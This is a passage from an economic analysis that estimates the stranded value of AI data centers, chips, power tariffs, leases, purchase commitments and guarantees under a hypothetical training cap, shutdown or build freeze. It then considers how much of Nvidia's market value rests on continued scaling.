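Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and all four companies' ordinary cloud services. Nobody publishes the split, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* provides a basis for a rough estimate. Investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking doubled from 0.7% of US GDP to 1.4% by early 2026 because of the AI boom. If ordinary computing still accounted for 0.7% of GDP, AI would make up half of this investment. The true share is probably higher, because companies have also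 moved money from ordinary servers to AI. At a share of 60% to 80%, the four companies would have spent between $0.9 trillion and $1.2 trillion on AI.

If the money was spent at the same pace as chip purchases, depreciation would have removed about a fifth of its value by the end of 2026. The four companies own roughly two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so dividing by two thirds gives a worldwide total of $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

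Alphabet's balance sheet gives a similar result. The net book value of its property and equipment rose from $171 billion to $247 billion during 2025, according to the financial data site OpenCapital. Adding $200 billion of spending in 2026 and subtracting perhaps $45 billion of depreciation brings it to about $400 billion. If 60% to 80% of that is used for AI, and Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues report, the world total would be between $1.0 trillion and $1.3 trillion. This estimate could be too low, since Google pays less for its chips than most other companies.

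Data center power provides another check on the $1.6 trillion implied by chip sales. Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of server power. In September, the 86 sites it then tracked held about 44% of the world's AI computing. If the share is still about the same, the world has around 34 gigawatts of AI server power, which would have cost $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion to build at $38 billion to $44 billion per gigawatt. That is a little below the chip-sales estimate, as one would expect when many of the chips are not yet running.

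These estimates of the remaining value are imprecise and share some inputs, but all of them fall between about $1.0 trillion and $1.5 trillion, so $1.3 trillion is a reasonable figure for the calculations that follow.

### How long does a chip last?

Most large cloud companies write off their servers over five to six years. Critics argue that two to three years is more realistic because Nvidia keeps releasing much better chips, and that the companies are therefore overstating their profits. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. In its model, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

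Much of the disagreement over how long chips last comes from two meanings of "last". A chip can work for six years but stop being worth its electricity and space after three if newer chips do the same work for much less. Accountants need the second figure, the economic life, which depends on what customers will pay.

The prices of new chips put a ceiling on the resale value of older ones, because few buyers would pay more for a used chip than for a new one. Epoch AI estimates that the average price of Nvidia's H100 and its close successor, the H200, fell by only 17%, from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. But the H100 depreciated much faster when measured by the price of computing power. A B200 provides about 2.5 times as much computing power for $37,000, or roughly $14,600 for the equivalent of one H100, which is less than half of what an H100 cost in 2023.

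Customers nevertheless kept buying the older design, probably because they could not get enough of the newer chips. Nvidia sold about 330,000 H100s and H200s in the first quarter of 2025 and another 230,000 in the second, when the B200 was already available.

Rental prices support the same conclusion. Hourly GPU rates had risen 30% by May 2026, while chips on a three-year life should have been losing a third of their original value every year. Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that Anthropic now rents, opened in September 2024, so some of its chips were well into their second year when Anthropic took it over.

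OpenAI's spending gives an idea of what computing earns under large contracts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies spending of about $17 billion in 2025, when its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, or an average of about $13 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, and with running costs of $0.9 billion a year, an owner would need about three and a half years to earn back $44 billion. If the chips lasted only two years, the owner would not recover even the $30 billion spent on IT equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate much higher revenue for a new site at 2026 prices, nearly $200 million a month for 100 megawatts. With that revenue, an owner would recover the full cost in under two years, and the dispute over chip lifetimes would hardly matter.

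Some recent evidence also supports the critics. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6 times, because newer chips are especially good at running agents. Older chips are therefore worth less to the fastest-growing group of customers than their computing power suggests. Today's chips have also barely begun to face their toughest competition, Nvidia's Rubin generation. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet booked any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

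On balance, prices in 2025 and 2026 suggest that chips stay in use for at least four or five years, but those prices reflect a severe shortage. If supply caught up with demand, owners would retire old chips sooner. The calculations here assume five years and also give the result for three where the choice makes a difference.

### Better chips may stop arriving

A limit on frontier AI could lengthen the useful life of existing chips if it also restricted research into better ones, as MIRI's draft treaty would. A limit only on the size of training runs would not have this effect, because chipmakers could keep improving their products for inference.

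If a limit raised the economic life of IT equipment from five years to seven, the formula would give a remaining value of $901 billion instead of $823 billion, a gain of $78 billion for owners. If the life without a limit is only three years, as critics argue, raising it to five would add $166 billion. So people who think AI chips become obsolete fastest should also expect the largest benefit from a halt to chip progress. The gain would be smaller if chips wear out physically, which a treaty cannot prevent, and it would disappear if the law barred owners from running the chips.

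### The loss under a training cap

The stranded value is the remaining value minus the permitted-use value. Under a training cap, the permitted-use value depends mostly on whether customers want the computing that developers no longer need. A strict cap would displace between 18% and 33% of the world's capacity, as calculated in the previous section.

If demand for existing models grows quickly enough to absorb those chips, owners would lose little more than the special networking that training requires. Switches, network cards and cables make up roughly a tenth of the cost of a data center in Bernstein's breakdown. Even if all the networking in the converted sites became worthless, the loss would be only about $20 billion to $40 billion, and it would be smaller than that because inference also needs some networking.

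The loss is much larger if customers keep spending the same total on inference, as they would at an elasticity of one. The industry would then lose the money that developers used to spend on research and training. Because running costs are low, a fall of 18% to 33% in revenue would reduce profits by about 19% to 35%. The same percentage loss on $823 billion of IT equipment would be roughly $155 billion to $290 billion. Including a proportional loss on buildings would raise the range to $245 billion to $450 billion, but most buildings would outlast the surplus.

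A longer life for existing chips could offset a good part of this. Governments could also provide some of the missing demand. Ramzanali proposes that, after an AI crash, Congress turn stranded data centers into a public cloud that rents out computing for public purposes. He has a financial crisis in mind, but the same idea would work under a training cap, giving the owners a buyer and setting a minimum price for their equipment.

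### The loss under a shutdown

In a shutdown the chips would have almost no permitted use, so owners would lose nearly all of the $823 billion in IT equipment, plus between a fifth and a half of the $469 billion in facilities. The total is about $0.9 trillion to $1.1 trillion, or $0.75 trillion to $0.9 trillion if the equipment is assumed to last three years. Owners might be able to sell some processors, memory and storage, but the accelerators, which cost twice as much as all the other IT equipment, would have only scrap value.

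All these figures start from what the owners paid, but the data centers' market value could be well above that while computing is scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a new 100-megawatt data center at about $10 billion over its life, more than twice what it costs to build at $44 billion per gigawatt. But their model covers 12 years, far longer than the first set of chips would last, and includes a final sale value. Part of the $10 billion probably depends on chips the owner has not yet bought, so that part belongs under expectation value rather than equipment.

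### What a year's delay adds

The total grows quickly because the industry buys new equipment much faster than the old wears out. The table applies the same method to a limit that takes effect a year earlier or a year later. The 2027 figures keep chip purchases at $390 billion, which is cautious because Alphabet expects its capital spending to rise again that year. The training cap column shows the case in which demand does not absorb the displaced chips.

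| Limit takes effect at the end of | Remaining value of the stock | Loss under a training cap | Loss under a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.6 trillion | $75–140 billion | $440–510 billion |
| 2026 | $1.3 trillion | $155–290 billion | $0.9–1.1 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.8 trillion | $215–395 billion | $1.3–1.5 trillion |

Waiting from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 would add about $540 billion to the remaining value, or $45 billion a month. If purchases grew by half instead of staying level, the stock would reach $2.2 trillion and the increase would be nearly $80 billion a month.

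Advance notice could reduce the stranded value. If companies knew at the end of 2026 that a limit would start a year later, and stopped buying equipment, ordinary depreciation would lower the value of their existing stock by about $250 billion, to about $1.0 trillion, by the end of 2027. The $250 billion would not count as stranded, because the companies would have had the use of the equipment for that year. In practice, some buyers would probably hurry to install chips before the deadline, particularly if they expected compensation for whatever they owned on that date.

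### Half-built sites

The figures so far cover delivered chips and the facilities needed to house them. They leave out sites still under construction, where the owner has paid for concrete, transformers and labor but has no chips yet. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so an unfinished site ties up much less money than a finished one. The owner of an unfinished site can still lose a larger share of the money invested.

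A limit on AI would strand a larger share of the spending on a half-built data center than on a finished one, because someone still has to pay to finish it. Suppose an owner has spent $7 billion of the $14 billion that a one-gigawatt facility costs, and a limit then rules out AI on the site. If the finished facility would be worth $10 billion to an ordinary cloud company, the half-built one is worth $3 billion, because the buyer must spend another $7 billion on it. The owner loses $4 billion of the $7 billion, or 57%. The owner of a finished facility would lose $4 billion of $14 billion, or 29%. If the finished site would be worth less than $7 billion, nobody would complete it, and the owner could sell only the land, the grid connection and whatever equipment a buyer could move.

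No public source gives the total amount tied up in unfinished sites, but it can be roughly estimated from the pace of building. At the 2026 rate of chip purchases, the industry completes about $270 billion of facilities a year. If construction takes one to two years and spending is even, the average unfinished building is half paid for, so the amount tied up is the yearly total multiplied by half the building time in years, or roughly $140 billion to $270 billion. The big American sites that Epoch AI followed took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, but large sites usually open in stages, so their first buildings start earning revenue much sooner.

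In late 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater project to open in March 2026 and the last in September 2027, at a total cost of more than $100 billion. The data center moratorium in the U.S. Senate bill would let the site's finished buildings keep running but immediately stop work on the others. A permanent worldwide freeze would strand about $80 billion to $155 billion of construction if the average unfinished facility lost 57% of what its owner had spent.

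A training cap would do much less harm to these sites, because their owners could finish them for inference. A temporary pause would mainly delay them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $178 million, and a one-year delay $543 million, about 5.5% of its lifetime value. Those figures assume that the owner has not yet received the chips. If the owner has already committed to a delivery date, the chips would lose value in a warehouse until the building was ready.

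### Where the equipment is

Most of the physical loss would occur in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10% in China. If value were proportional to computing power, $930 billion of the $1.3 trillion would be in the United States, $130 billion in China and $230 billion elsewhere. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Malaysia has one of the five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks, a 473-megawatt data center in Johor.

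The Chinese figure is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and little information is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Owners of smuggled chips would find it hard to report a loss, let alone ask for compensation.

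China's share of the money may also differ from its share of the computing power. Huawei's Ascend 910C costs around $20,000 and has about three quarters of the computing power of an H100, so each unit of computing power costs nearly twice as much as it does with a B200. But data centers are cheaper to build in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the construction cost of a 400-megawatt data center at about $2.4 billion there and $4 billion in the United States. Chinese companies are also spending far less. ByteDance planned capital spending of about $23 billion for 2026, including some $13 billion for AI processors, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. Alphabet's planned capital spending for that year is almost nine times as large.

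These shares describe where the chips are, but their owners are sometimes in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that American cloud companies often build abroad and that Chinese companies rent computing in other countries. A limit in one country could therefore strand equipment that belongs to investors in another.

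## Contracted power, leases and chip orders

AI companies have also committed to pay for things they have not yet received, such as electricity for the next decade and buildings still under construction. These commitments would remain in force under a limit, so a company that could no longer train models would still owe rent on the data center it had planned to use. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that seven companies have about $3 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. That is more than twice the $1.3 trillion of value remaining in the world's AI data centers. Most of the $3 trillion would not be stranded, because the loss on a commitment is what the buyer still has to pay minus what the delivery would be worth under the limit, and much of what one company loses on a contract goes to another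 company.

### How a data center secures electricity

A large data center can get its power from the local utility, a long-term contract with a power plant, or its own generators. Many sites combine these sources.

AEP Ohio, a utility that serves central Ohio, publishes its terms in unusual detail. Since July 2025 it has had a separate tariff (a public schedule of prices and conditions) for data centers above 25 megawatts. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* requires a developer to show that it controls a site and to pay up to $100,000 for a study of how the grid could serve it. The developer then has 60 days to sign two contracts. One, a letter of agreement, requires the developer to repay all of the utility's building costs if it cancels the project, or delays it by more than 12 months, before the power is due to start. The other, an electric service agreement, fixes the amount of power (the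 contract capacity) and how quickly the customer will work up to it. Once the lines are ready, AEP Ohio switches on the supply and the contract period begins.

In Ohio these contracts cover only the delivery of electricity. The customer buys the electricity itself from a competing supplier or takes the utility's default supply. Large buyers often sign a power purchase agreement (PPA), a promise to buy a plant's output at a set price for many years. Some PPAs are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays a minimum amount whether or not it uses the supply. Others are purely financial. The plant sells its power to the market, and the buyer pays or receives the difference between the market price and the agreed price, so closing the data center doesn't change what the buyer owes.

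If the buyer can resell the power, its loss depends on the price:

yearly loss = electricity under contract × (contract price − resale price)

A one-gigawatt site that runs at 85% of capacity uses about 7.4 million megawatt-hours a year. If the site has agreed to pay $70 per megawatt-hour, then closes and can resell the power for only $50, the owner loses about $150 million a year. Over 15 years, that loss has a present value of $1.1 billion at a 10% discount rate. If the market price is $70 or more, the owner loses nothing.

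Some developers generate their own power. *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* (LeFlore, 2026) describes how xAI has run its Memphis data centers since 2024 on dozens of gas turbines, which it mounts on wheels and calls temporary. A developer that owns its turbines owes no minimum utility bill for that power when its data center stops, although it may have a take-or-pay contract for gas. It can also sell the turbines. Nobody can move a nuclear reactor, so its value after the data center shut down would depend on whether it had a grid connection large enough to sell its output.

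### What a one-gigawatt site would owe in Ohio

Under the tariff book that AEP Ohio (2026) issued for September, a new data center's contract lasts for a ramp-up period of up to four years plus another eight years. A large customer pays for at least 85% of its contract capacity every month, even if it uses no power. During the ramp-up, the 85% applies to a smaller capacity, which starts at half the full amount. The customer cannot leave early until five years after the ramp-up, and then it must pay an exit fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges.

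A one-gigawatt site would connect directly to the high-voltage network, where the main charge is $6.74 a month for each kilowatt:

1,000,000 kW × 85% × $6.74 ≈ $5.7 million a month

With the fixed customer charges, that comes to about $69 million a year. A few other small charges would raise it slightly, and the rate can change during the contract. At today's rate, the minimum charges for the full 12 years total about $750 million.

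| When a shutdown takes effect | What the owner owes AEP Ohio |
|---|---|
| Before the power is due to start, if the owner cancels | All of the utility's building costs |
| When the contract has begun but the site never switches on | About $970 million over 12 years |
| At the end of a four-year ramp-up | About $550 million over eight years |
| Five years after the ramp-up | An exit fee of about $210 million |

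A customer that never starts operating owes more than one that has been running, because the tariff bills it for its full contract capacity from the beginning. Paying the exit fee at the earliest date allowed saves the customer nothing, because three years of the contract remain and the fee equals three years of charges.

For a site that has just reached full power, the $550 million has a present value of about $370 million. That is roughly 1% of the $34 billion it cost to build and equip the site, assuming one gigawatt of total power, which supports about 770 megawatts of servers. An owner in Ohio would therefore lose far more on idle chips than on minimum charges for power. A two-year pause would add only about $140 million in these charges.

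The bill could be several times as high in Virginia, where Dominion Energy serves the largest data center market in the United States. *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares Dominion's new tariff, which takes effect in January 2027, with four others. Dominion's tariff has a 14-year minimum term, and its minimum charges cover power plants as well as wires. The average demand charge, which depends on a customer's peak use, is $244 a year per kilowatt, compared with about $81 for the Ohio transmission charge. A one-gigawatt customer with ten years left could owe up to $2.4 billion, or $1.5 billion in present value. The Virginia and Ohio charges are not fully comparable, because an Ohio customer may have a separate contract for the electricity itself.

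At the other extreme, Feng and colleagues found no minimum bill in the tariff of Oncor, a Texas utility, or in the older Georgia Power tariff they examined. Newer contracts are usually stricter. Utility Dive reports that, in a survey of 55 tariffs by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, the average minimum term was five years for tariffs proposed before 2025 and 12 years for later ones, and that exit fees are becoming more common. Some utilities allow a little flexibility. Ameren Missouri, for example, lets a customer cut its contract capacity by up to 20% without paying a fee, according to *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026).

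The figures for Ohio and Virginia also give a rough ceiling for the country. American AI data centers have about 32 gigawatts of total power, if the country's share of power matches its 72% share of computing. If all of them had just reached full capacity on terms like these, their operators would owe between $12 billion and $48 billion in present value after a shutdown. The true figure for running sites is probably lower, because many signed before the stricter tariffs existed. AEP Ohio's older data center customers have a minimum of 60% rather than 85%. The estimate excludes losses on PPAs and obligations under contracts for sites that have not opened.

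### Who else could use the power

Electricity that a data center no longer needs can go to other users, which reduces the loss wherever power is scarce. Feng and colleagues note that the price of generating capacity recently reached a record in PJM, the regional market that includes Ohio and much of Virginia, because data centers were growing quickly and new power plants were late. An owner who signed a power purchase agreement (PPA) earlier, at a lower price, might profit by reselling the electricity.

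A shutdown would free as much as 32 gigawatts of power in the United States, and prices would fall just as the owners tried to resell. Part of the owners' loss would be a transfer to households and factories, which would pay less for power. A training cap would lower prices much less because most of the computing would continue.

AEP Ohio's tariff allows a customer to transfer up to 25% of its contract capacity to another data center instead of paying some of its exit fee. Both companies must attest that no money changed hands beyond the costs of the transfer, so the customer cannot sell a scarce grid connection at a profit. The transfer would also be hard to arrange in a shutdown, because only data centers that run ordinary software would be looking for power.

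Dedicated lines and remote plants are the main exceptions. A line that serves only one campus has no value to anyone else unless a new user takes over the campus. A power plant built beside a remote data center may have no line that can carry its output to a city. *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?* (Woods, 2026) points out that someone still has to finance a transmission line that nobody uses.

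### When other electricity customers pay

Utilities borrow to build lines and plants and recover the cost through their customers' bills over decades. If a data center stops paying, the utility can ask its regulator to let it collect the rest from its other customers. Wood Mackenzie's *Large load tariffs* finds that the minimum terms in the 20 tariffs it examines are far shorter than the 20 to 30 years over which utilities usually recover the cost of generation and transmission. If a utility spends $1 billion on equipment with a 30-year recovery period and the data center pays each year's share for only 12 years, shareholders or other customers must cover the remaining $600 million, unless a new user arrives.

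Other customers are also exposed if the data center's owner goes bankrupt. Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a customer without a strong credit rating and ample cash must provide collateral or a guarantee equal to half of the minimum charges for the whole contract, or about $375 million for the one-gigawatt site. The requirement falls by a year's charges for each year the customer pays on time. If the customer went bankrupt in the first six and a half years, about $375 million of the remaining charges would be unsecured.

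E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) finds no quantitative evidence so far that other customers have subsidised data centers. But demand kept growing in the years it covers, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen if many sites stopped at once. A utility can usually replace the demand lost when one factory fails, but a frontier AI limit would affect all of its AI customers together. Ohio's regulator gave this kind of shared risk as a reason for treating data centers differently from other large users. Its order, quoted by EPRI, refers to "data center industry-wide risks" that other types of customers do not bring.

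Strict tariffs reduce the exposure partly by discouraging speculative projects. AEP Ohio told its regulator that the new terms had cut its forecast of additional demand from 30,000 megawatts to about 5,700, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), although critics dispute that the tariff is working. If AEP Ohio had built for the original forecast, its other customers could have had to pay for lines to sites that never opened. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) calls such tariffs the most potent legal tool now available against the cost of failed projects, while Wood Mackenzie considers them inadequate. Both can be right, because a tariff can protect other customers for 12 years but leave them exposed for the next 18.

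### Leases that have not begun

Until a company can start using a building it has leased, the lease appears only in a note to its accounts, not as a debt. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the total of these unstarted leases for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle at about $1.3 trillion in November 2026. *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (中财网, 2026) puts it at $1.09 trillion in early August, nearly four times the lease debts already on their balance sheets. Microsoft alone had $329.1 billion of such leases at the end of June, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier, according to BTW Media's report on its annual filing.

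The $1.3 trillion is a sum of payments that run into the 2040s, so its present value is much lower. Oracle's $260 billion of leases start between its 2027 and 2029 financial years and last 15 to 19 years. If all the leases followed a similar pattern, with 17 equal yearly payments starting three years from now, the present value would be about $0.5 trillion at a 10% discount rate or $0.7 trillion at 6%. The 6% rate is probably better for a binding commitment by a company with strong credit.

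Even that figure overstates what a limit would destroy, because the landlords have not yet spent most of the money for the buildings. Suppose a landlord needs another $10 billion to finish a data center, and the tenant has agreed to rent payments worth $13 billion. A limit then reduces the finished building's value to $6 billion. If both sides honor the contract, the tenant loses $7 billion, the landlord makes its expected $3 billion profit, and $10 billion of construction produces something worth $6 billion. Both would do better if the tenant paid the landlord between $3 billion and $7 billion to cancel. That payment only moves money between the companies, and nobody spends the $10 billion.

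Unstarted leases therefore add little to the stranded value of equipment and buildings. The money already spent on unfinished sites belongs in the earlier estimate for construction, and the landlord's $3 billion is expectation value. But the leases could greatly affect which companies survive. Oracle warns that its lease terms may not match its customers' contracts, so it could owe rent for a decade after a customer such as OpenAI left.

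Most of these leases are hard to exit, but some depend on conditions, and BTW Media notes that Microsoft does not disclose what share of its total is contingent. A build freeze would help tenants more than a training cap would. If the law stops the landlord from finishing the building, the tenant can usually cancel the lease once a delivery deadline passes, leaving the landlord and its lenders with the loss. Under a training cap, the landlord can still deliver a lawful building, so the tenant has to pay.

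### Chip orders and cloud contracts

A purchase commitment is a signed promise to pay for equipment, power or buildings that the seller has not yet delivered. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) shows that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon count theirs differently, which makes totals hard to compare. The largest recent count, by the Wall Street Journal in August 2026, found that nine companies had $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments and $1.2 trillion of unstarted leases, most of which they cannot cancel, according to *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍* (董). A narrower count in July, by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, found $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at five companies, according to *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026).

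The $1.9 trillion is almost five times the $390 billion that the world is likely to spend on AI chips in 2026, partly because it covers several years and goods other than chips. It also includes the commitments of Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, so the total can include both a cloud company's order for a chip and the chipmaker's order for parts of that chip.

Cancelling a chip order early saves the cost of making the chips, just as stopping work on a building saves the cost of finishing it. During a shortage, a chipmaker can release one buyer and sell to the next, so a binding order may cost little to escape. Under a worldwide limit there would be no next buyer, and the chipmaker would have good reason to insist on payment. A build freeze would be particularly hard on buyers, because they could lawfully receive the chips but might have nowhere to install them.

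AI labs have also made very large purchase commitments. According to VectorShift, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, on top of earlier commitments that had already helped lift Microsoft's signed but undelivered sales to $392 billion. The additional commitment alone equals five years of OpenAI's present spending on computing from all suppliers. To pay for it, OpenAI would need rapid revenue growth or more money from investors, and a limit would make both less likely. Much of the loss would then pass to Microsoft, which would have data centers and leases but no customer able to pay for them.

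### Getting out of a contract

Buyers would look for a legal way out of these contracts. A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents it from keeping its promise. Such clauses often do not excuse a party from paying money, since a ban on training does not stop a company from paying rent. They are more useful to suppliers. If the law forbids a chipmaker to ship its chips, the clause may protect it from a claim for late delivery, and the buyer normally does not have to pay for chips it never receives.

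A change-of-law clause sets out who pays if a new law makes the contract more expensive or impossible to perform. It may let the parties renegotiate the price, or let one of them pay a fee to end the contract. Such clauses are common in long contracts for power and construction, but companies rarely publish them, so how much of the $3 trillion they cover is unknown.

AEP Ohio's tariff requires customers to pay the minimum charges "regardless of the customer choosing to curtail, reduce, suspend ...". An owner under a shutdown order could argue that it had not chosen to cut its service. The argument might fail, because the charges exist to pay for lines the utility has already built. However, the state regulator can cancel or change the tariff by order, so Ohio could forgive the charges. The utility's shareholders or its other customers would then have to cover them.

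Where a contract has no relevant clause, an American court may still release a party if a new law has destroyed the whole purpose of the deal, though the standard is strict. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), the California Supreme Court held a car dealer to its lease after wartime orders restricted the sale of new cars, because the premises were still valuable for other uses and the dealer could have foreseen the restriction when it signed in 1941. Both points would count against AI companies under a training cap. Their data centers could still run existing models, and any company that signed a lease after March 2026 did so when a bill to stop data center construction was already before the U.S. Senate. A tenant would have a better case under a shutdown, especially if its lease allowed no use except AI.

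All these rules decide which party to a contract takes the loss. They can reduce the total loss only by stopping the parties from building or making something that nobody will be able to use.

### How debt divides the loss

Similarly, if a company owns $10 billion of chips and a limit reduces their value to $3 billion, the loss is $7 billion whether or not the company borrowed to buy them.

| How the owner paid for the chips | Owner's loss | Lender's loss | Chipmaker's loss | Total |
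|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own money | $7 billion | $0 | $0 | $7 billion |
| A $7 billion loan secured only on the chips | $3 billion | $4 billion | $0 | $7 billion |
| The same loan, with a $2.5 billion guarantee from the chipmaker | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 billion |

If a loan is secured only by the chips, the lender can seize them when the owner stops paying but cannot claim the owner's other property. This protects the lender well when one borrower fails and other companies want its chips, but poorly under a limit, because the limit that left the borrower unable to pay would also lower the chips' resale price.

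Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana is a well-documented example of a site that belongs to a separate, special-purpose company. LeFlore reports that the financing included $27 billion of debt, none of which appears on Meta's balance sheet. According to 董, Meta at first signed a four-year lease that starts in 2029, with options to extend it to 20 years. The bondholders need many more than four years of rent to get their money back, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the shortfall if it leaves early and the site is then worth less than a set amount. Meta recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considered a payment unlikely.

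A limit could make that payment much more likely. If Meta left in 2033, when the bondholders were still owed $24 billion and the site was worth $10 billion, the shortfall would be $14 billion. Meta would pay it up to the guarantee's maximum, and the bondholders would lose the rest. Without the guarantee, they would lose the full $14 billion.

Chipmakers now offer similar support to their customers. 董 cites a Bloomberg estimate of about $70 billion for residual value guarantees and similar arrangements, with Nvidia and Broadcom among the companies providing them. Nvidia has since arranged for six Wall Street firms to set up pools of more than $500 billion to finance its customers' projects. It may guarantee part of the future value of some of them, up to 25% of a project, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel*. If it gave the maximum guarantee on $500 billion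 of projects, it could owe up to $125 billion, in addition to the $105 billion of lease and power payments it has guaranteed for OpenAI's Ohio campus. A limit could trigger many of these guarantees just as Nvidia was losing sales of new chips.

Lenders also pass on their losses. Ramzanali points out that private credit funds invest on behalf of pension plans, retirement accounts and life insurers, so a saver with no AI shares could still lose money if a data center's owner defaulted. Widespread defaults could also do harm beyond the stranded value, through legal costs, forced sales and reduced lending to other businesses. Unlike the fall in the chips' value, this harm would depend on how much the owners had borrowed.

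## How much of chipmaker and lab valuations rests on continued scaling

Guarantees and contracts move losses from one company to another. Shareholders could also lose the profit they expect from chips not yet sold and models not yet trained, which no contract covers. For the hypothetical data center company, this expectation value was $8 billion of a $20 billion total. Analysts can't observe the split for a real company, so they infer it from earnings and market value.

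### The growth-opportunities formula

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year, pays all of it to shareholders and never grows. Investors who require a 10% return would pay $10 billion for it. If its shares are worth $25 billion, the other $15 billion must come from something else, and the standard formula attributes it to growth:

market value = current yearly earnings ÷ required return + present value of growth opportunities

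The last term counts only what future investments will be worth beyond their cost. A company that spends $10 billion on a data center worth exactly $10 billion has grown, but its shareholders are no richer. If competition had already pushed returns down to what investors require, a limit could cancel a great deal of investment but remove very little expectation value.

The formula works best for mature companies. When profits double in a year, the answer depends heavily on which earnings go into it. Nvidia reported earnings of $117 billion, excluding stock-based pay expenses, for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. At a 10% required return, those earnings are worth $1.2 trillion. Earnings at the pace of its latest quarter are worth more than twice as much. The answer also depends on the required return, and nobody knows the right one for AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the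 AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses 15%, from a range of 10% to 25%. Moving from 10% to 15% cuts the value of current earnings by a third.

The formula is especially hard to apply to AI labs because they charge most of their research against this year's revenue, although the research is meant to produce next year's models. Their reported profit therefore understates what their existing products earn. The formula also assumes that current earnings would continue if growth stopped, which is a poor assumption for a company that sells equipment to expanding companies.

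### Nvidia on its latest earnings

In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, NVIDIA earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, both about double the year before. At that rate it would earn $261 billion a year, which would be worth $2.6 trillion at a 10% required return if earnings continued indefinitely without growth. The quarter's earnings of $2.70 a share imply about 24.2 billion shares, so every $100 of share price represents $2.4 trillion of market value. At an illustrative market value of $5 trillion, or $207 a share, growth opportunities would account for the remaining $2.4 trillion, or 48%.

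It would be a mistake to conclude that Nvidia's shareholders would keep the other 52% under a limit. Most of the chips that Nvidia sells today add to the world's stock, and only a few replace chips that have worn out. If the stock stopped growing, customers would buy only replacements:

yearly replacement demand = installed stock ÷ chip life

The chips bought from 2022 to 2026 cost about $730 billion. If they last five years, replacing them would cost $146 billion a year. Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the latest quarter. Using the same proportions as the earlier estimate of chip purchases, that implies worldwide AI chip purchases of about $460 billion a year. If buyers only replaced the chips they already have, sales would fall by about two thirds.

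Nvidia's profit would fall further, because the cost of its engineers and other staff would not shrink automatically. If its 75% gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products), operating expenses and other businesses stayed the same, its yearly profit would drop from $261 billion to about $76 billion.

| Chip life | World replacement demand per year | Nvidia's yearly profit | Value of that profit at a 10% return |
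|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $229 billion | $125 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 4 years | $180 billion | $96 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| 5 years | $146 billion | $76 billion | $0.8 trillion |
| 6 years | $122 billion | $62 billion | $0.6 trillion |

A short chip life benefits the company that sells the replacements, though it hurts the companies that own the chips. On the five-year assumption, $4.2 trillion of a $5 trillion market value is at risk, or 85%, compared with 48% under the formula. The correction also matters at other share prices.

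| Nvidia's market value | Share that rests on growth, by the formula | Share at risk if sales fall to replacement |
|---|---|---|
| $4 trillion | 35% | 81% |
| $5 trillion | 48% | 85% |
| $6 trillion | 56% | 87% |
| $7 trillion | 63% | 89% |

Even this may overstate what Nvidia would earn. The installed chips are new, so very few would need replacing soon. If chips last five years, the $10 billion of chips bought in 2022 would need replacing in 2027, followed by $32 billion in 2028 and $108 billion in 2029. Nvidia would make almost no money from AI chips for two years, and the delay alone would lower the present value of its replacement sales by about 12%. A strict training cap would also displace 18% to 33% of the world's AI capacity. If nobody wanted that computing for anything else, replacement demand would settle at $98 billion to $120 billion a year. Nvidia would struggle to keep a 75%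 gross margin in such a market, and at 50% its yearly profit would be only about $40 billion.

On the other hand, demand for replacement only is an extreme case for many limits. If customers want the stock to grow, they have to buy chips for that too:

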